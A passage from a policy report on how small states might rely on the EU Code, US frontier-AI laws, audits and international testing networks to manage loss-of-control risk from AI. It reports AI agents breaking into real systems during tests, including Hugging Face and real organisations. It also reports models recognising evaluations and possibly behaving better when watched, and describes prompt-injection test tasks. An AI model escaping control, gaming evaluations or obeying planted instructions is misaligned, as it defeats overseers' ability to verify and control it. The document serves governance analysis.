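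The Code comes closer than the management standards to treating loss of control as a reason to stop a release. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable under its own framework should not release the model, and the AI Office can challenge the signatory's judgement. But nobody issues a certificate. A foreign government can see that a company has signed, but the full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office. The Code requires public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

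The Code is also hard to apply without lawyers. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, interprets a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the text's wording, context and purpose and ends with a detailed checklist. A ministry with a few officials could copy the checklist but would struggle to tell whether a company's answers were true.

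A state could cite the Code today, since the text is free to read. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, for example, would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as meeting a duty under the bill if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's Act, which covers codes of practice. A similar clause elsewhere would turn a voluntary commitment to the EU into a local obligation, though local authorities would still have to detect any breach.

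States without AI expertise might get part of the Code's benefit without citing it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement about this. Some argue that signatories will follow the Code everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a different model for each market costs too much. Others reply that a company can sell the same model worldwide and give only its European customers the full documentation. Both could be right, in which case a small state would receive the safer model but little evidence that it was safer.

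### Three American laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier models, which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws' main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first, and the other two reuse much of its wording.

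All three explicitly cover loss of control. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass any test. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides what to do when a model reaches them, and publishes both in a framework that it must then follow. California can fine it up to $1 million for departing from the framework or misleading the public. Apparently, a developer could lawfully release a model with a known tendency to evade control under SB 53, if its framework allowed the release and it described the risk honestly.

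A foreign state that required companies to comply with such a framework in order to do business there would be making a dynamic reference to a text that the regulated company writes and can revise. The company has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it.

SB 53's incident reporting rules also have a gap. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests, and nobody has reported an injury. A developer could plausibly argue that it did not have to report a similar break-in.

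The laws differ in what they make available to outsiders.

| Document | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | Public | Public | Public |
| Results of risk assessments at release, and how far outside evaluators took part | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | To the state within 15 days, confidential | To the state within 72 hours, confidential | To the state within 72 hours, confidential |
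| Anonymised yearly report on incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |
| Assessments of risk from models in use inside the company | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Independent audit report | None required | None required | Public with redactions, from 2028 |

The first two rows are the most useful to another state, and they are free. A small ministry can read what a developer found when it assessed a model and whether anyone outside the company took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

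The incident reports would be more valuable, but a foreign ministry has no right to see them. California may pass them to its own legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's rule is looser. Under the text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), the responsible office may, at its discretion, send reports to "other governmental entities", but the text does not specify whether these include foreign governments. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A small state could ask New York that year to share reports.

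### What the Illinois auditors will check

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their internal controls and their compliance with its AI safety law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires this.

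The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The report must describe the auditor's methods and any material departures from the law, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

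These safeguards are better than those the German certifier of PIP's breast implants worked under, but the subject of the audit is similar. The auditor will check whether the developer did what its framework promised. A developer whose framework sets a lax threshold for loss of control can pass the audit by keeping to it. A foreign state could still learn from a bad report, since a company that breaks its own rules at home is unlikely to be more careful abroad.

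### How a type certificate differs

When Brunei accepts an American type certificate, it knows which design the FAA approved, and the manufacturer needs further approval to change that design. AI models now update weekly, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact* from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, so certificates issued once a year quickly go out of date. A developer can also change what a system does without retraining the model, by giving it new instructions or access to new tools. SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially modified model, but lets the developer define "substantially" in its own framework.

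Aircraft certifiers also have a much better idea of what to test. Decades of accident investigations have taught them how metal fatigues, how engines fail and how aircraft stall, though the 737 MAX showed that they can still miss a danger. ITU reports that most AI benchmarks measure accuracy or speed, and that laboratories doing deeper safety evaluations rarely use compatible methods. AI tests can also be hard to contain. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen cases, over ten evaluation runs at the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A model that deceives its overseers might also behave better during a test than in service, which an aircraft wing cannot do.

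The FAA answers for an aircraft's design as a public authority, but no government does the same for a frontier model. The developer assesses its own model under the Code and the American laws, and a private firm issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The UK institute tests models, but as CEPA notes, it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. The difference from aviation is smaller than it first appears, because aviation relies on self-assessment too. The FAA left Boeing to approve the safety assessment for MCAS, for example. Victims also usually cannot sue the FAA over a bad design approval, because the US Supreme Court largely ruled out such claims in 1984 in a case about an aircraft of the Brazilian airline Varig.

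Aircraft are also much easier to find than copies of an AI model. Each has a serial number and a registration mark, so when a design proves unsafe, Brunei can list every affected aircraft on its register. Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model under another name and remove its safeguards, and the main duties in the American laws don't apply to a small company that does so, because its revenue is too low. A state cannot keep a register of copies, but it can register the data centres large enough to run many powerful agents. This would catch the biggest users and miss someone with a few machines in an office.

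For these reasons, a developer's framework is more like an airline's safety manual than a type certificate. An importing state can learn from the manual and punish an airline for ignoring it, but no state treats such a manual as proof that the aircraft's design is sound.

### Would a small state do better alone?

Even so, a state might reasonably borrow these texts because anything it wrote itself would be worse. CEN and CENELEC, with experts from across Europe, took more than three years to finish one harmonised standard. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that none outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. If only one small market imposed a technical rule, a developer would probably ignore it or stop selling there. Companies also like published standards. Alexandru Voica of the video company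 Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave the firm structure, while rigid laws such as the EU's struggled to keep pace with the technology.

This is a good reason for a ministry with a handful of officials not to attempt its own test for frontier models, but a much weaker reason to treat a foreign certificate as enough. Suppose again that an AI agent in a rented data centre hacks into a hospital in a neighbouring country. If the data centre's owner held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the ministry would know that the owner had a procedure for AI risks. EN 18286 probably would not apply. The Code and the American laws would apply to the model's developer, which may have had no contact with the model since publishing its weights.

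The ministry might have learned from the developer's risk assessment that the model was good at breaking into networks. It could then have told data centres to check the identity of customers who run that model at scale. But it would have needed its own legal power to give that order and another to have the machines switched off, and no foreign certificate provides either.

The law should also make the owner's certificate only one of several conditions, or the owner could use it as a defence after the break-in. Fixed thresholds may also need updating. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, because a model trained with less computing power may become just as dangerous. A country that copied this threshold into its own statute would need to follow that review.

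SB 53 also offers a useful model for states that want to adopt outside rules. California may designate federal rules on incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that declares it will follow those rules then counts as complying with California's reporting duty, but breaking them also violates California law. The state must end the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify. The Senate's version of the Illinois act goes further and allows federal rules to substitute for the whole act, but only if they require comparable independent audits.

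A low-capacity state could adapt this clause by naming California's or New York's reporting rules in place of federal ones. The state should also require developers to send it the same incident reports on the same day, since otherwise it might learn of a breach only when an American prosecutor brought a case. Adding a recipient to a report would take a developer almost no effort. A developer with no office or assets in the country could still ignore the rule, so the state should also require reports from the local data centres and resellers that it can fine.

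## Can international testing networks do the testing for other states?

A ministry that reads a developer's safety framework and risk assessment still has only the developer's word for what the model can do. A test by another government would be better evidence, and public institutes from nine countries and the European Union have formed a network that tests models together. But the network has published experiments in testing methods and advice on testing, not judgments on whether particular models are safe. Other states can learn from that work, but as of December 2026 they cannot use it the way Brunei uses an American type certificate.

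### Ten members

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to a UK government press release of December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China and India are not members. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

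NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a notice from the US standards agency, describes a group of government bodies that concentrates on the science of AI evaluation, as its new name suggests. The network doesn't license models, and its members cannot use it to order a company to withdraw one. Nothing it has published commits them to test a model when another country needs the result.

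### Three rounds of joint testing

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined every joint exercise the network had published by October 2026. They found three, the most recent from July 2025, so the newest joint results cover models that are now well over a year old.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
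| February 2025 (languages and cybersecurity) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages; separate cybersecurity tests | Singapore for all ten languages; UK for cybersecurity; Japan and Australia ran tests of their own |
| July 2025 (agents) | Four main models, identified only by letters | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking; France and South Korea ran variations |

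The pilot found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. The testers also used another AI model as an automatic grader, which disagreed with human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, an Indian language. A government therefore can't assume that automatic grades are equally reliable in every language.

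### The agents exercise of July 2025

The third exercise is the most relevant to loss of control because it tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one led by Singapore and the other by the UK.

In Singapore's part, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for reading files. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send somebody the user's money or private data. A third group was also harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Most tasks came from public test collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, with 156 tasks in each.

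Model A, a large model with unpublished parameters, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed about 23%. Depending on the task, an agent passed if it refused a malicious request, resisted a hidden instruction, or handled a risky task by completing it safely or asking for clarification. The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate the tools in a risky task.

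Canada's team analysed the Farsi results and found that both models scored higher in Farsi than in English on the tasks where the user meant no harm. The team concluded that the models were not competent enough in Farsi to carry out the hidden instructions, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A government that took the higher scores as reassurance would therefore have been mistaken.

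The automatic graders also did worse than they had in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, and they disagreed with the reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case they classed a request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the UK's part of the joint testing exercise, agents had to break into practice systems and find a hidden string of text. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests. The three began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time.

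Most changes made little difference, but both models did much worse on one set of challenges than on the other. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The report's detailed analysis identifies the affected model as Model E, but its list of key findings names Model F. An official who read only the key findings would probably not notice the mistake.

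Some of the tests were faulty. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test machines in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look worse at hacking than it is. For a government deciding whether to restrict the model, underestimating its ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

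### Can anyone compare the scores?

Seah and colleagues are cautious about their numbers. In Singapore's part, each score came from a single run. If the 156 tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, Model A's 57.1% in English would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Some human reviewers also forced a pass or fail where others marked a task as impossible to judge. Reviewers disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

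The exercise also showed that identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison, because a setting that suits one model can make another perform worse. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test, and checking that every task can be solved. Two competent institutes could follow this advice and still choose different settings and publish different scores for the same model. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) states that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, so a ministry that used the scores as a safety ranking would be using them for an unintended purpose.

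### What the 2026 guidance covers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced it after a meeting in Seoul, in a post titled *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade.

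The guidance advises evaluators to first decide why they are testing and what they want to measure, and then choose a test that measures it. They may adjust their prompts to bring out the model's full ability, but they should not report scores on the questions they used for those adjustments. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score. Evaluators should also keep complete records and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

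A ministry that never runs a test could use this advice as a checklist for reading other people's tests. An official who can't write the code can still ask whether the evaluator kept the final questions separate and whether anyone compared the automatic grades with human ones.

The guidance mostly concerns capability, meaning what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system's safeguards) and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. Suppose that a government wants to know whether an agent in a local data centre might copy itself to another machine. The questions it would need to answer fall almost entirely outside the guidance:

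| Question | Kind of work | In the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know how to copy files between servers? | Automated capability test | Yes |
| Can it copy itself when it has a real computer to work with? | Agentic test | No |
| Does it try to do so when nobody has asked it to? | Propensity test | No |
| Do the controls hold when somebody tries to break them? | Red-teaming | No |
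| Is one attempt in a thousand runs acceptable? | Interpretation | No |

The third question is the closest to loss of control, and a high capability score cannot settle it. Knowing how to copy files is useful to every system administrator and does not make a model dangerous. The July 2025 exercise went further than the guidance by testing agents. Skill at hacking would help a model escape, but the exercise did not test whether an agent would copy itself or resist shutdown.

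The network may fill some of these gaps. The guidance says that much of its advice also applies to agents and refers readers to other publications on testing them. AISI expects the network to pay particular attention to agentic capabilities in its next round of work. Each government will still have to interpret the results itself.

### Testing too late, and from outside

Even good tests may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the timing of the incident supports its case, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during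 OpenAI's own tests.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on all frontier AI companies to admit embedded evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, to disclose their methods, findings and access, and to receive no payment that depends on what they find. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. These arrangements exist because the developer agreed to them, and a small state has no part in them beyond learning what the assessors publish.

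### When a model recognises the test

Some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested. In the July 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues noticed this at least twice for Model A and five times for Model B in English alone. One agent invented personal details for a US Social Security number application, then described the task as an exercise and warned that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

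If a model detects that it is being tested, the result can be wrong in either direction. The model might behave well because it is being watched, and the test would then miss a danger. Or it might do something it would refuse to do in real use, because it treats the situation as simulated, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. Treating a real situation as simulated can also cause harm, as when Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into the systems of real organisations.

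Evaluators can search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, and the network recommends in its guidance that they report any they find. The network also warns there that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. More realistic tools would help make tests harder to recognise. Several agents in the 2025 exercise seem to have noticed the simulation because the tools behaved oddly. Until researchers can measure how often models recognise a test without mentioning it, a government should treat good behaviour in a test as weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

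### What a non-member would need

Zambia's regulator had confidential reports on the exact product when it approved lenacapavir. A government would need four things to use another state's AI test in the same way, and most of them do not exist yet.

| What the state needs | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access to unpublished findings | Advice that evaluators may share them with trusted governments; no procedure by which a non-member can ask |
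| The exact model version | Advice to record and report it; the July 2025 report does not even name the models |
| A pass mark | None |
| Notice when a result is withdrawn or corrected | No procedure in the network's guidance |

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible but withhold material such as methods for defeating safeguards. It says they could send that material securely to trusted parties, such as members of the network. It also lists governments generally among the trusted parties, so a non-member state could ask for the withheld material.

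The version matters because a model's name is not enough to identify what was tested. According to the network's guidance, different companies can host the same model with "materially different capabilities", for instance if one has compressed it to save money. An importing state would need to know the version, the host and the safeguards in force, and check that local customers use the same combination. This check is the AI equivalent of WHO's sameness check, and an official could do much of it by comparing two documents.

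A pass mark is harder to supply. The "pass rate" in the 2025 exercise is the share of tasks that an agent handled properly, and nobody has decided what share would be enough. Any threshold would also have to allow for chance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If a state required 80%, this result could not show whether the model's true accuracy met the requirement. The state could require the whole interval to lie above 80%, but the model would then have to score well above 80% or be tested on many more questions.

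Fourth, governments need notice of corrections, because tests can have faults like those in the 2025 exercise. If an institute discovers a year later that missing files had lowered a model's hacking score, every government that relied on the score should hear about it. The guidance includes instructions to document such faults and consider repeating the affected tests, but none to warn others. Aviation regulators use airworthiness directives to give such warnings about aircraft.

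A small state could obtain confidential reports, the identity of the tested version and notice of corrections through an agreement with a single institute, such as Singapore's or the UK's. A diplomat could negotiate this agreement, but the institute has little reason to sign unless it gets something back, such as incident reports or help with a language it cannot test. The state should still set the pass mark itself, because that is a political choice about how much risk to accept.

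### Learning to test

The network is more useful for teaching states how to test. Its guidance is free, and so are Inspect and Moonshot, two testing programs it recommends, which come with many public tests installed. AISI also describes advice from France's institute that evaluators with little money should first identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these reveal something.

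Kenya's experience shows how far a state can get by taking part in a testing network. In February 2025, its institute assessed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. Five months later, it was writing new tasks on phishing and impersonation, and its staff are co-authors of both reports. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises. Singapore designed the scoring and ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform. Nothing in the published record gives Kenya the right to repeat the tests or reuse the tools.

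Lack of money may not be the whole explanation, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. Adan and colleagues stress that both countries may have chosen their roles and the reports may omit some of the work. They still recommend that each member receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Otherwise, a state could contribute for years without becoming able to test a model on its own.

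A state new to testing should not begin with AI agents. The News reported that a mistake by Irregular, a commercial testing firm, had let OpenAI's agents reach the internet. An inexperienced ministry would probably be more likely than a specialist firm to make such a mistake.

Other evaluations cost little. With no dedicated funding, a team at South African universities tested how well AI models recognise sentiment in five southern African languages, using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. This test does not measure loss of control, but similar local knowledge would help with a weakness the network has found in its own methods. Its automatic graders are least reliable in some of the languages its members know least well, and it tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member. A non-member could offer to check the grades in its own language, which requires people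 who speak it well and can recognise local frauds.

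## What have states without frontier developers borrowed so far?

No certificate or shared test result for advanced AI is ready to adopt, but many governments outside the United States and China have written AI rules, several using ideas from the EU. They have mostly borrowed categories and procedures. Very few require anyone to test whether an AI system stays under human control.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

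Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions where no frontier developer is headquartered: the EU and nineteen others, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In June and July 2026, they searched official texts for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They usually counted each relevant section of a law, guideline or strategy as one provision, then coded who had to act, how binding the text was and the consequences of a breach. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

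The sample consists mostly of richer or larger states because the researchers chose places that matter as markets or regional rule-makers. It includes no states like Niue or Solomon Islands, which probably have even fewer AI rules. The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU's coverage looks so complete.

Of the 382 provisions the researchers found, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU accounted for 26 of these and Brazil for 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own. Counting only binding law understates the practical force of some guidance. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. But this pressure works on companies that need something from the government,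 so a foreign developer with no local licence or public contract has much less reason to comply.

### Many tests, few duties

The study found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it in sixteen jurisdictions. Six were in binding law, and four of those required an evaluation. Only two of the four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act on AI, applied to the company that built the model. The study is inconsistent about South Korea, since its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

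Ninety of the 136 provisions involve self-assessment, and thirty allow an independent assessor. Most of the provisions specify a kind of test but not what result counts as a failure, so a state that copied them would still have no pass mark.

Only four provisions call for testing whether a system can be controlled, and none of them is in binding law. One is in India's AI guidelines, and three are in an assessment framework from the Australian state of New South Wales. The framework includes questions about whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. A government circular requires the state's agencies to use the framework, but only for AI they adopt themselves. A small ministry could copy these questions into its own purchasing rules at almost no cost, but it would then have to trust the supplier's answers or find someone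 able to check them.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. In the UK, companies can also choose not to submit their models for testing. Schwab and colleagues say the other bodies lack the power to act because of their legal mandates, not because they lack technical skill. A low-capacity state, by contrast, can easily give a regulator the power to suspend an AI system but has nobody to evaluate the system.

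A November 2026 index by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found a similar pattern in an assessment of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The index comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and Chinese AI companies were among the contributors. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against treating the results as a ranking.

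### Why the borrowed category misses loss of control

Schwab and colleagues found that jurisdictions outside South Korea had taken up the EU's category of high-risk uses. No jurisdiction in the sample had adopted by name the EU's separate category of general-purpose models.

Classifying AI systems by their use suits many dangers. Whether a program that ranks job applicants is unfair depends on how an employer uses it, so it makes sense to regulate the employer and the product. But a model acquires the ability to copy itself or evade its overseers mostly in training, and that ability carries over to every product built on the model. An agent that writes software for a shop may run on the same model as one that helps run a power grid. Under a use-based law, only the second is likely to need an assessment, although either could break into someone else's network.

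South Korea comes closest to the EU's approach. Its decree covers models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that also meet tests of how advanced they are and how severe their effects could be. But the Korean law does not name loss of control as a risk to assess. Only five provisions in the sample required an assessment of loss-of-control risk before a model's release, all of them in EU texts.

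### Vietnam's law in detail

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025, about two months after the date of a draft in VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025). According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), the drafters took many of the law's concepts from the EU's AI Act. Vietnam wrote those concepts into its own statute without citing the Act, so later EU amendments and decisions have no effect there.

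Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), in LuatVietnam's English text, divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and providers classify their own systems. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use and again after any significant change. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, adds detail. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) summarises the decree's rules on documents and certification, and Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* sets out its article on classification. Together, the law and the decree cover most of what a foreign developer would need to know.

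| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who assesses a high-risk system? | A registered or recognised assessment body, if the system is on a list for compulsory certification; otherwise the provider or such a body |
| Does a foreign certificate count? | Not automatically; Article 32 only encourages mutual recognition of results |
| Do international standards count? | For the classification paperwork, Vietnam recognises equivalent international documentation standards; the law names no international standard for the assessment itself |
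| Must a foreign provider have a local presence? | A legal contact point for any high-risk system; an office or authorised representative if certification is compulsory |
| Does the classification cover models? | Only when a model is part of a particular system |

Vietnam could borrow more. Article 13 refers to assessment bodies "registered or recognized" under other laws, which might include foreign ones. Product Compliance Institute's *Vietnam* (2025) lists a draft circular on mutual and unilateral recognition of conformity results in general, which the government could apply to AI. Article 13 also requires assessments to follow the country's legislation on standards where technical standards for AI exist, so an international standard could gain legal force if Vietnam adopted it as a national one.

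Vietnam issued its AI rules before the institutions meant to apply them were ready. In May 2026, VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) reported that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out assessments. In June, the online portal for notifying the government was still not running. The list of high-risk systems took effect only on 15 August, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The list covers 46 systems, 31 of them in transport, and gives the assessment route for each.

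Systems already in use when the list took effect must comply by March or September 2027, depending on the sector. Both dates fall before December 2027, when the high-risk rules in the EU law that Vietnam copied begin to apply. Vietnam's first assessors will therefore have few European certificates or finished standards to draw on.

The list also shows the limits of classifying AI by use. Its six sectors are education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, court proceedings and transport. An agent that writes code in a rented data centre would normally fall outside all six, so nobody would have to assess it before use. Article 4 of the law makes human control a principle for all AI, but Article 14 makes it a specific design duty only for high-risk systems.

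Vietnam would have more power after something went wrong. Under Article 12, developers, providers, deployers and users must respond to serious incidents, which include events likely to cause significant damage to cybersecurity. Authorities can then demand that an AI system be suspended, recalled or reassessed. If the agent broke into a hospital network, the ministry could act without showing that the agent was high-risk. But a data-centre owner that only rents out computing power does not clearly fit any of those four roles, so the company best placed to switch the machines off might have no duty that the ministry could enforce.

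In *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, Nong praises the European-style approach of Vietnam's law but questions whether regulators have the expertise and money to oversee sophisticated AI. Vietnam has about 100 million people and plans to build its own AI models. A much smaller country that copied the law would have even more trouble finding staff to enforce it.

### Accredited auditors in Kenya, Nigeria and Dubai

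Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills under which a regulator would accredit private AI auditors. Schwab and colleagues compare this with how governments already oversee auditors in finance and product standards. Kenya's bill would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Neither bill had passed by 30 July 2026.

A state that accredits auditors doesn't have to do the audits itself, but someone still has to judge whether the auditors are competent. Kenya has some staff who have worked on international AI tests. A country without such staff could rely on the global accreditation arrangement instead.

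Dubai's international financial centre, a business zone with its own laws, has gone further. In 2026 its data protection commissioner set up AI certification under an existing power to accredit certification bodies. The scheme supports two conditional bans on commercial AI use, both in the centre's 2023 data protection rules. Certifiers check, among other conditions, that people keep control of the system. Schwab and colleagues call the scheme the most explicit arrangement for outside certification in their sample. But it probably covers only what data protection law covers, so an agent that handles no personal data could fall outside it.

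Dubai's use of an existing body is typical. Of the 144 public bodies that the study found working on AI, about four in five existed before they took on that work. India, for example, has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations should report to its computer emergency team within six hours. A low-capacity state could do the same with its own cybersecurity rules, and the hospital break-in would then trigger a report whatever the AI's official purpose. But a borrowed rule covers only the kind of harm its drafters had in mind, so an agent that resisted shutdown without exposing data or interrupting a service might never be reported.

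### Should other states copy the EU?

Copying saves drafting time, as Vietnam's quick passage of its law suggests, and can make rules more compatible. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while South Korea's threshold is 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest model rules, unless its developer rebutted the presumption, but would fall below South Korea's threshold. Developers would face many such differences if every small market chose its own threshold.

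Critics object that European rules may not suit other countries. Chile's government proposed a text closely modelled on the EU's Act, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted, and academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. Their opposition doesn't prove that the text's European origin was the problem. Vietnam's list shows that a government can adapt a borrowed category. Seven of the list's 46 entries concern ethnic and religious affairs, including AI that decides applications without an official's review. But adapting the category took months of additional work and required knowledge of how local agencies use AI.

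Countries that copy the EU's rules also have little say in them. Poorer regions have had little representation even in wider negotiations. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, and none was from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. A country that copies EU law also has to keep track of when the EU changes that law, as it did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

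Another dispute is whether states need to copy rules at all. Switzerland has hardly any rules of its own on general-purpose AI, which an expert reviewer for the study attributed to its reliance on the reach of the EU's Act. This approach worked fairly well for privacy. According to Christoph, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, companies rebuilt their data systems to meet EU privacy law and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. AI companies have no such incentive to apply EU rules everywhere, because they can vary the paperwork by market without changing the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules might force changes to the model itself if the EU specifies them early enough.

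If Christoph is right, a small state gains little by copying European rules on how to build a model, because it will receive the same model as Europe anyway. It has more to gain from copying the duties to hand over documents, because without those duties it may never see the risk assessment. It should ask for the same documents that the developer already prepares for Europe. A special local version would cost the developer more, and the ministry could not compare it with what other states receive.

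## Does accepting a foreign certificate discharge the legal duty?

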